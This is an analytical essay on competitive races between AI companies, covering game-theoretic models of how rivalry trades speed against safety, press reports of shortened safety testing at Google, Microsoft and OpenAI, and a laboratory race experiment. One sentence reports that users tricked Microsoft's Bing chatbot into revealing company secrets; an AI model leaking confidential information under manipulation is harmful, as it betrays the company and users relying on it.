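*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind. Each team has a random capability, c, between zero and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between zero and one. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters a lot and cutting corners gains little.

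A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. For a company, enmity measures the same thing as the gap between the two prizes in the drug example. If e is zero, the company does not care who wins, and if e is one, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any rival's. A team that cuts its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But with n teams, it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). With two teams and both µ and e equal to one, s is 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 50%. If e is only 0.5, both teams take full precautions.

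The paper's formulas also give the chance of disaster when teams know more. The figures below use µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams and extra information both make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to take enough risk to discourage the second team. If it is ahead by only 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and so accepts a 90% chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake it.

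Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk. If µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

The result about information depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) treats the outcome as partly luck, so a small lead only improves a team's chances. It found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. In less decisive races, public information was often safer than private information, because teams that discovered they were far apart competed less. The race became more dangerous when the losers' AI could also cause harm,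 because losers tend to have cut more corners and each team can rely on the others' precautions.

### What a month is worth to one lab

In these models, a race is a single choice about how much risk to take. Gan adds time, so we can compare how much danger a month's delay removes with how much a company loses by waiting. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company, or lab, chooses a fixed share of its computing power to put into developing more capable models.

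Delay has two opposite effects on the danger. It allows more safety research, each month of which cuts the remaining hazard by about 8%. But the labs also spend longer with dangerous systems they do not yet know how to control. For labs working at the speed Gan assumes, the first effect is about four times as large as the second. If safety did not improve over time, delay would only add danger, and neither a racing lab nor the industry as a whole would want it.

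Suppose three labs expect their industry to be worth $3 trillion at the end of this period, barring a catastrophe. The winner gets a prize of $1.5 trillion, and each lab gets $500 billion whether it wins or not. If they are equally likely to win, each lab expects $1 trillion.

Gan uses κ (kappa) for how strongly arriving early affects who wins the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. In the main case κ is 7.5%, so arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to 35%, which is worth $25 billion. The lab also receives its money a month sooner, which is worth another $2.5 billion at a discount rate of 0.25% a month. The total is $27.5 billion, or 2.75% of what the lab expects to receive.

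Let V be the hazard that a month's delay by all three labs would remove. One lab that delays alone removes only a third of it. The lab will accept the delay if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that V has to be at least 8.25%. In general, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's value, here one half.

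A common rule that delayed all three labs by a month would leave their chances of winning unchanged. The industry would lose only the interest on its $3 trillion, about $7.5 billion, and would take the whole reduction in hazard into account. It should therefore accept the delay if V is at least r, or 0.25%, while the racing lab would require a V 33 times as large.

If V were 6%, for example, a month's delay by one lab would remove a 2% hazard, a benefit worth $60 billion to the three labs together. That lab would receive only $20 billion of the benefit and would give up $27.5 billion, so it would refuse to wait. But $25 billion of its loss would go to its rivals as better chances of winning, so the delay would cost the industry as a whole only $2.5 billion.

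Of the 8.25% that a racing lab demands, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 points from the part of the danger that falls on other labs, and the remaining 7.5 points from the contest for the prize. That last part contains κ multiplied by π, so it disappears if arriving early does not help a lab win, or if the winner gets no more than anyone else. The argument from market structure to racing assumes that neither is the case.

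### How decisive a head start has to be

κ measures how close the contest is to winner-take-all. When κ is zero, the prize is awarded at random, regardless of when each lab arrives. When κ is very high, the first lab to arrive almost certainly wins. The table gives Gan's results for three labs and, for each value of κ, the implied chance of winning for a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other.

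| κ per month | Chance of winning with a one-year lead | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 3.75% | 44% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 7.5% | 55% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 15% | 75% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Under a common rule, the labs would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%. Even in the main case, a lab with a full year's lead would lose almost half the time. Labs in this model can therefore race very hard in a market that is far from winner-take-all. Halving the prize's share of industry value has almost the same effect as halving κ, because only the product of the two matters to the labs.

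Nobody has measured κ for AI. Gan chose the value of 7.5% because it makes the labs put half of their computing into capability research, which is an assumption about their behavior. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. The table therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain racing at that speed, given that much danger, but it cannot show that real labs face a strong contest.

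The labs might instead be moving fast because they see less danger. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A month's delay then removes a hazard of only 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. The gap in risk between racing and following the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, discounting and the neglect of danger to others would be enough in the model to make labs go at least as fast as Gan assumes, even without a contest. Gan notes that AI researchers in surveys give a median of 5% to 10% for comparable outcomes, although they were not asked to assume a race at full speed. A manager who shared their view could choose to move fast even if the winner got no prize.

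The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest from the main case lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If each lab first had to count all of the danger its own research creates, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would close only the last 39% of the gap. The order matters because a lab that counts a third of the danger gives every benefit of speed three times as much relative weight as a lab that counts all of it. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap, or 44% in the lower-risk case.

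The model also leaves out what labs earn from customers before the takeoff period ends. Those earnings give AI companies a reason to release models quickly even if no one ever wins a final prize. However, the lead on tests changes often, which suggests that a head start does little to determine who leads. A company that expects leads to start compounding would still act as if κ were high.

Extra safety work does not remove the labs' reason to hurry. In the model, if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the labs would raise the share they spend on capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they could. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, to leave the race as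 fast as before.

### Does another competitor make the race faster?

In Gan's main calculation, two labs would take 28 months and have a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five labs would take 15 months and have an 81% chance. With more labs, each one has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. The calculation assumes that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger, the incentive to hurry is greatest with three labs and then falls, but the total danger still rises with each lab up to five, the largest number Gan tested.

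Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They keep the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the total goes into speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does.

Economists had already disagreed about whether each firm in a patent race works harder when it has more rivals. In the earlier example, four drug companies would spend $18.75 million each, compared with $25 million each for two, but combined spending would rise from $50 million to $75 million. Loury also found that each firm invests less when it has more rivals. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde assumed in 1980 that a firm keeps paying for research until someone succeeds, and found that each firm then spends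 faster when it has more rivals. In all these models, more competitors bring the discovery forward.

Giving each firm more computing power or money always makes AI arrive sooner, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but it can lower the risk in some markets and raise it in others. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy, reports that extra resources are more likely to improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then do more work on both speed and safety. Limiting computing power, which many people propose to slow AI down, could therefore make AI more dangerous when there are few firms. Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

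If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, the number of competitors might matter much less. No lab could get ahead, so an extra month of effort would not improve any lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's models, so each lab would have to take all of the added danger into account. Gan shows that the labs would then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule.

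In practice, publication would work less well than in the model. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and a lab can keep its best methods secret while publishing the rest. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also use the published work. Releasing an AI system's weights does not meet the condition either, since a developer can do so without explaining how it trained the system.

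### Racing for something that is not worth having

A company may keep racing even if it expects the outcome to be bad for it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens once the market is above a critical size. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris article that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it joined the race, so if its rivals are going to build the technology anyway, it might as well try to win.

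Suppose a company values winning at 10, losing to its only rival at −10 and a catastrophe at −90. If both build advanced AI, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows the company's expected payoff for two probabilities that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe.

| Who builds | Payoff if the risk is 5% | Payoff if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the company | 5 | −10 |
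| Both | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the rival | −14 | −26 |

At a risk of 20%, the company would not want to build even if it were sure to win. But if it expects its rival to build, it gets −18 by building and −26 by holding back, so it builds.

Making the catastrophe worse does not change that choice. If the catastrophe were valued at −180, the company would get −36 by building and −44 by holding back, and the difference would still be 8. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more detailed model, where the winner gets a large prize and later arrivals get little. In that model, a worse catastrophe enlarges the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which firms deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. Liability could still deter a firm, because it would fall on the firm that caused the harm rather than on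 everyone equally.

People often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. The 5% column fits this description. Building is better for the company whether or not its rival builds. An agreement to stop would need enforcement, since each side would gain by breaking it.

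*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is higher. In the 20% column, a company that knows its rival will hold back gets zero if it also holds back and −10 if it builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. Each side wants to keep an agreement as long as it is sure the other will, so the difficulty is giving both sides that assurance.

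The game changes when the risk of catastrophe reaches W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the damage from a catastrophe. In the example, W is 10 and D is 90, so the threshold is 10%. The essay points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be in their interest.

The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But it can make a company need more confidence that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. At a risk of 20%, the company in the table will hold back if it is more than 44% sure that its rival will too. If the harm from losing were 20 instead of 10, it would have to be more than 55% sure.

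The objection is weaker for a company that counts only its shareholders' losses. If the company is worth $1 trillion and would gain another $1 trillion by winning, its shareholders would lose as much in a catastrophe as they would gain by winning. The game then remains a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reaches 50%. A reader of the essay suggests that some leaders may also expect to gain a lot personally from winning, since advanced AI could save them from dying of old age.

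The essay also assumes that a company either builds or doesn't, but companies can choose any speed in between. In Gan's model, a lab that works slightly faster than the common pace improves its chance of winning and adds only a little danger, so it has a reason to break the agreement even when racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Gan calculates that if one lab alone kept to the common pace, its two rivals would cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when a company can convincingly commit to slowing down itself, and they are more hopeful than Gan that everyone would benefit. They add that companies calling for regulation may be acting in their own interest, since common limits would spare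 them from sacrificing safety to keep up.

### When companies can see and answer each other

A lab in Gan's model chooses its speed once, but the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time and observe each other's progress. Knowledge about safety advances steadily, but more slowly than firms developing AI at full speed. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge, and it ends both firms' profits.

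Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 10% and lowers its rival's by 6%, and safety advances half as fast. Two firms that race each make an extra half-year of progress every year compared with firms that keep pace with safety. Their profits grow by an extra 2 percentage points a year, half the difference between 10 and 6. If racing carries a risk of disaster below 2% a year, the extra profit outweighs the danger, and the firms will not keep to the slower pace.

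A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, because its own profit grows 5 points less (half of 10). If the risk is above 5% a year, a firm slightly in the lead would still do better to slow down for a while, so racing forever is not stable. When the risk is between 2% and 5%, firms will race if they expect each other to race, but can go slowly if they expect each other to do the same.

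| Risk of disaster while racing | Stable outcomes for firms that start level with safety |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing |
| 2% to 5% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing |

The two limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the growth in a firm's profit from its own development, β is what its rival's development takes away, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. The limits take this form if the risk is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety. Faster progress on safety lowers both limits, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

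Even when the risk is high, the leading firm may prefer to keep racing if it thinks safety research is many years behind. Waiting for that research would mean giving up years of growth, and the firm would still face the danger in the meantime.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, stronger business stealing can help firms keep to a slow pace. If a rival's development cost a firm 8% of its profit instead of 6%, the lowest level of risk at which firms could keep to that pace would fall from 2% to 1%. In Gan's model, a stronger contest always makes labs go faster. The results differ because firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond at once. A firm that speeds up cannot take much from a rival that immediately does the same, and stronger business stealing makes racing together less profitable for both.

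This protection weakens if firms can hide their progress. Suppose a firm's newest models stay secret for six months and the safe pace of development is half of full speed. A firm that races in secret will be three months of full-speed development ahead by the time its rival notices, and it can keep that lead. At intermediate risk, firms can therefore sustain the slow pace only if the delay before rivals notice is short enough. Such delays already exist, as with Anthropic's unreleased models. Evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten them by telling rivals and the public about progress before a release.

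Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite of this result: more information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, each team makes one choice and cannot respond to what others do, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut safety. Firms that can respond can use the same information to check that a rival has slowed down. AI companies seem more like these firms, since they update their plans every few months. But a company that learned its rival was weeks from a decisive breakthrough might have no time to respond, and would be closer to the teams in the model.

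Trust between firms matters even when they have good information. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop developing but can't start again. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does, so the problem is one of "coordination, not competition". They cite a discussion at Davos in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement.

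If each firm thinks its rival will probably never stop, every equilibrium in this model ends in disaster. With more trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and with high trust they are very likely to stop. Faster monitoring can help because a firm that stops can show its rival sooner that it has stopped, but it can also hurt because each firm may prefer to wait for the other to go first.

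### The contest to become a monopolist

A single company with no possible rivals would have little reason to race. With one lab, the contest part of Gan's condition disappears, and the company would accept another month of delay if it removed a hazard of 0.25%. It would take 69 months, as long as three labs under a common rule. In the main case of *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm sees at once when the other stops, two rivals never stop earlier than a monopolist and may go further.

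But the chance of becoming that monopolist makes the contest more intense. In the example of the $3 trillion industry, the winner's prize was half the total value. If the winner took all of it, a racing lab would slow down only if a month's delay removed a hazard of at least 15.75%. If the prize were a tenth of the total, the threshold would be 2.25%.

A government that wanted to slow the race could therefore find it hard to reduce both the number of companies and the size of the prize. Allowing two AI companies to merge would leave fewer rivals, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help in some circumstances. But if the remaining companies expected the government to allow the last two to merge as well, or not to restrain the eventual winner, each would have more to gain from winning. A rule that made a dominant company share its profits or give rivals access to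 its technology would reduce the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also finds that sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first.

A monopolist that fears a newcomer may still race to protect its position, as Microsoft did when Netscape's browser seemed to threaten Windows.

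## Whether rivalry has reduced safety work at AI companies

If the race models are right, a company will do less safety work when a rival catches up or pulls ahead. Since 2022, staff at several AI companies have told reporters that something like this happened before a release. Most spoke anonymously, and the companies dispute parts of what they said. A company can also rush a release for reasons unrelated to competitors.

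### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

Google had a chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the team behind Meena, a language model Google built in 2020, wanted to add it to the company's voice assistant. Executives refused because Meena did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. They were also sensitive to criticism after firing two prominent AI ethics researchers.

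ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December. The fullest account of what followed is Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Google scored new products' readiness in several categories. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told colleagues that products still needed 100% on child safety, but that 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

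In March 2023, members of Gennai's team judged that Google's chatbot Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. One employee who tested it found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Gennai overruled the team, according to people familiar with the matter, and Google released Bard soon afterwards as an "experiment". Gennai replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

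In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous source claims that managers refused to let employees examine Bard's data because Google was "losing to ChatGPT". But Google's ethics staff had held little power for years. The company had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team by early 2021, and most ethics reviews were voluntary. Competition from ChatGPT therefore explains the lower thresholds better than it explains the reviewers' lack of power.

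The thresholds also fit the prediction that competition affects some kinds of safety work more than others. A failure on child safety would probably bring lawsuits and public outrage, while many users would never notice a biased answer.

Microsoft was openly racing Google when it added OpenAI's technology to Bing in February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he hoped this would make Google "come out and show that they can dance" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move more slowly and train the model further, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team. Microsoft went ahead, and users soon tricked Bing into revealing company secrets, while some received false or bizarre answers. *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023) describes how Microsoft then limited the chatbot's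 responses. OpenAI's warning carries some weight because it was Microsoft's partner and knew the model well, although its own ChatGPT competed with Bing for users.

*In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, a blog post that excerpts a New York Times report, quotes an email by the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things that could be fixed later. He wrote that the first company to introduce a product "is the long-term winner just because they ...". He sent the email about a month after the Bing chatbot launched, so it is evidence of how at least one executive thought, but not of why Microsoft chose the launch date. Microsoft and Google replied that they had limited the first release of their chatbots and built filters against hate speech and harmful content. Microsoft released its chatbot about six weeks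 before Google, but Bing remained a distant second in search.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. The Washington Post reported that testers squeezed these checks into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

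A member of the preparedness team agreed that the timing had been tight but said that a week was enough. The team had held practice runs and arranged for evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the results were alarming, the company would release an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

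Nobody in the report said that OpenAI chose GPT-4o's launch date in response to a rival's move. OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests that it wanted to upstage Google. But a company can choose a date for publicity and still leave enough time for testing if it sets the date once the model is nearly finished.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described fewer resources for testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for newer models,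 and that one tester called the change "reckless". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI pointed to its updated Preparedness Framework. City AM's explanation is that OpenAI is racing to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, but OpenAI did not give that reason itself.

A company would find it hard to test a model for six months at the current pace of releases, because the model would probably come out behind several others.

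Shorter tests do not always mean less testing overall. A company that releases six models a year and tests each for four weeks does 24 weeks of testing, about as much as one that tests a single model for six months. If each model differs only slightly from the last, much of the earlier testing may still apply. But the four-week tests would all miss a flaw that takes eight weeks to find.

OpenAI took more time over at least one release that it could not undo. Before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it checked whether someone could retrain them to help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI says outside assessors reviewed its methods and results over several weeks.

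The complaint about Google that spring was that it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune (2025) asked whether Google had given the model to British or American government testers, and a spokesperson did not answer that question. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. Google may still have carried out safety tests, but they are harder to judge without the model card.

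### The code red of December 2025

Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he told staff to put off work on advertising and autonomous agents and to improve ChatGPT. Goldman (2025) notes that Google had used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had declared code reds before, whenever it wanted people to focus on one goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

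OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. Its executives said the model should not be seen as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its date, according to Kahn's *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025). Some customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the memo.

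Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to postpone the release of GPT-5.2 so that it could improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. They may have wanted a better product rather than more safety tests. The work that OpenAI is known to have postponed was commercial. Rivalry clearly changed the company's priorities that month, but there is no good evidence that it shortened the model's safety tests.

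### Resignations and other reasons to hurry

Two resignations from Anthropic in 2026 drew attention to the same issue. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, wrote in his resignation letter that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say why he was leaving (CNN, 2026), so his letter is weak evidence about the effects of rivalry. Anthropic thanked him for his work and said he had not been the company's head of safety.

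In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of caring more about beating each other and global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). He was judging their general priorities, which is weaker evidence than a record of a cancelled test. Anthropic had recently said that it was taking action to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to PBS.

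Coxon's complaint covers both the rivalry between the two companies and competition from abroad. The companies also have financial motives. Mills (2026) notes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and had to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. During the code red, Keegan suggested in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* that Altman feared OpenAI couldn't pay for $1.4 trillion of deals if ChatGPT fell out of favour.

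Financial pressure and rivalry are hard to separate because investors prefer companies that are ahead. Suppose a company owes $5 billion a month for computing and a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month. Even without rivals, the company would have a reason to hurry, because it has that bill to pay and another month of tests would cost it about $1 billion in delayed sales. If a competitor had just released a better model, the company could also lose customers who would not come back.

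Governments also influence release dates, and sometimes slow releases down. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that officials wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns. If OpenAI tested that model for longer than its predecessor, this would not show that competition had weakened.

### A race in the laboratory

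An experiment can remove many of these other motives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as companies competing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Players earned 1 point each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe development. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

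The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who had gone further won 100 points. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The rules may explain the first result. The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe.

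| Maximum risk | Safe in every round | Unsafe in one round | Unsafe in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

If both players always choose safe development, they tie and split the prize. One unsafe round would break the tie, and when the maximum is 90%, that round carries only a 10% risk of a setback. Players are therefore almost as tempted to get slightly ahead of a cautious rival at 90% as at 60%.

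Fernández Domingos and Han failed to confirm their predictions, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would play unsafe next by about 1.9.

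The evidence that people took more risks when they were behind is weaker, although the paper's title refers to this finding. The result was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimated effect was the opposite, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

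Such patterns need to be confirmed by a new experiment, because anyone who searches a large data set is likely to find some by chance. Both players' choices also depend on everything that has happened between them, so the correlation does not prove that one unsafe choice caused the next. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while an accident with advanced AI could also harm rivals and the public.

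The experiment's most important limitation for the argument about market structure is that every pair competed for the same prize. It therefore cannot show whether people take more risks in a winner-take-all contest than in one where the loser also does well. To test that, some pairs would have to compete for 100 points and others for, say, 60, with 40 for the loser.

Earlier tournament experiments varied how much went to the winner. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise several of them and report that people often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all or when they were unlikely to win. The results also depended on details such as whether someone had won or lost before.

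A larger gap between the winner's and loser's prizes might encourage players to take risks. Suppose a shortcut carries a 10% risk of leaving a player with nothing but otherwise raises the player's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If the winner gets 100 points and the loser gets none, playing safe is worth 50 points on average and the shortcut is worth 54. If the same 100 points are split 60 to 40 between winner and loser, playing safe is still worth 50, but the same shortcut is worth only 46.8.

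These tournaments are evidence that individuals take more risks when the gaps are larger. The effect on AI companies could be weaker or stronger, because they have boards, lawyers and safety teams, and far more to lose.

### When safety helps a company compete

Competition can also lead to more safety work if companies lose customers when their products fail. For example, an insurer that lets an AI agent pay claims will not want one that invents policy numbers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, Simo said the model had improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety", so OpenAI evidently thought some of its audience would care. But companies such as Box and Zoom had tried the model before its release, and the praise OpenAI shared from these early testers was for its coding and use of software tools rather than its safety.

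The safety improvements that Simo listed concerned self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance on ChatGPT, which were also the subject of lawsuits. On the day of the launch, a new suit alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and OpenAI already faced several others over suicides. OpenAI said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The lawsuits may have encouraged this work, although OpenAI might have done it anyway. Lawsuits are less useful against harm that victims cannot trace to one company, or a catastrophe so large that the company could never pay for it.

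Fear of embarrassment made companies cautious for some years. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay soon after releasing it in 2016 because users got it to make offensive remarks, and Google held back Meena. After ChatGPT's success, waiting also carried a risk. In February 2023 an advertisement showed Bard making a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google released Bard six weeks later. Investors may have been reacting as much to Google falling behind Microsoft as to the mistake. If so, the fall in the share price would have been a reason to go faster.

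Anthropic argues that competition can produce a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and others copy it to avoid looking careless. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied safeguards to what its models could do. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause. A policy is also easier to copy than to carry out. Five months after publishing its framework, OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week.

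Anthropic's growth doesn't necessarily show that customers reward safety. The company has long presented itself as the most responsible of the leading AI companies, but its models are also popular for coding, which alone could explain why businesses buy them. Buyers may also mean something different by safety. Mills reports that some see open-weight models as a safer alternative, although developers cannot recall these models.

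A researcher could study which safety tests customers value by offering businesses two models of equal quality and price, one of which had passed longer tests for misuse. If businesses chose the tested model only when the tests covered errors in their own work, competition would improve reliability but do little to reduce catastrophic risks.

### What would count as causal evidence

The most convincing evidence would be records of how long a company planned to test each model and how long it tested it. A company usually does not control when its rivals release their models, so some releases will fall during its tests more or less by chance. Suppose a company plans 30 days of tests for every model. If it completes 29 days on average when no rival releases anything, but only 18 when a rival takes the lead halfway through, competition has probably shortened its testing by 11 days. A researcher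 would then need to check whether the models with shortened tests caused more trouble after release.

Even with these records, the effect of rivalry on safety work would be hard to measure. Companies hear rumours about each other's plans and may start to hurry before a rival's release. There have also been few major releases. Hill and Stein could compare competing protein researchers with groups under less pressure to publish first, but every company at the frontier of AI has strong rivals.

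The public record is also biased in both directions. Reporters hear about rushed tests from staff unhappy with them, while a company that spends an extra month on testing may attract no attention. However, confidentiality agreements can stop employees from describing problems. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release staff from such agreements so that employees could warn regulators and the public. Outside evaluators with access to a company's schedules could avoid some of this bias by recording the planned length of each test before it began.

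## When AI companies slow down, alone or together

Several AI companies have published rules on when they would hold back a dangerous model, and these rules often include exceptions that depend on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

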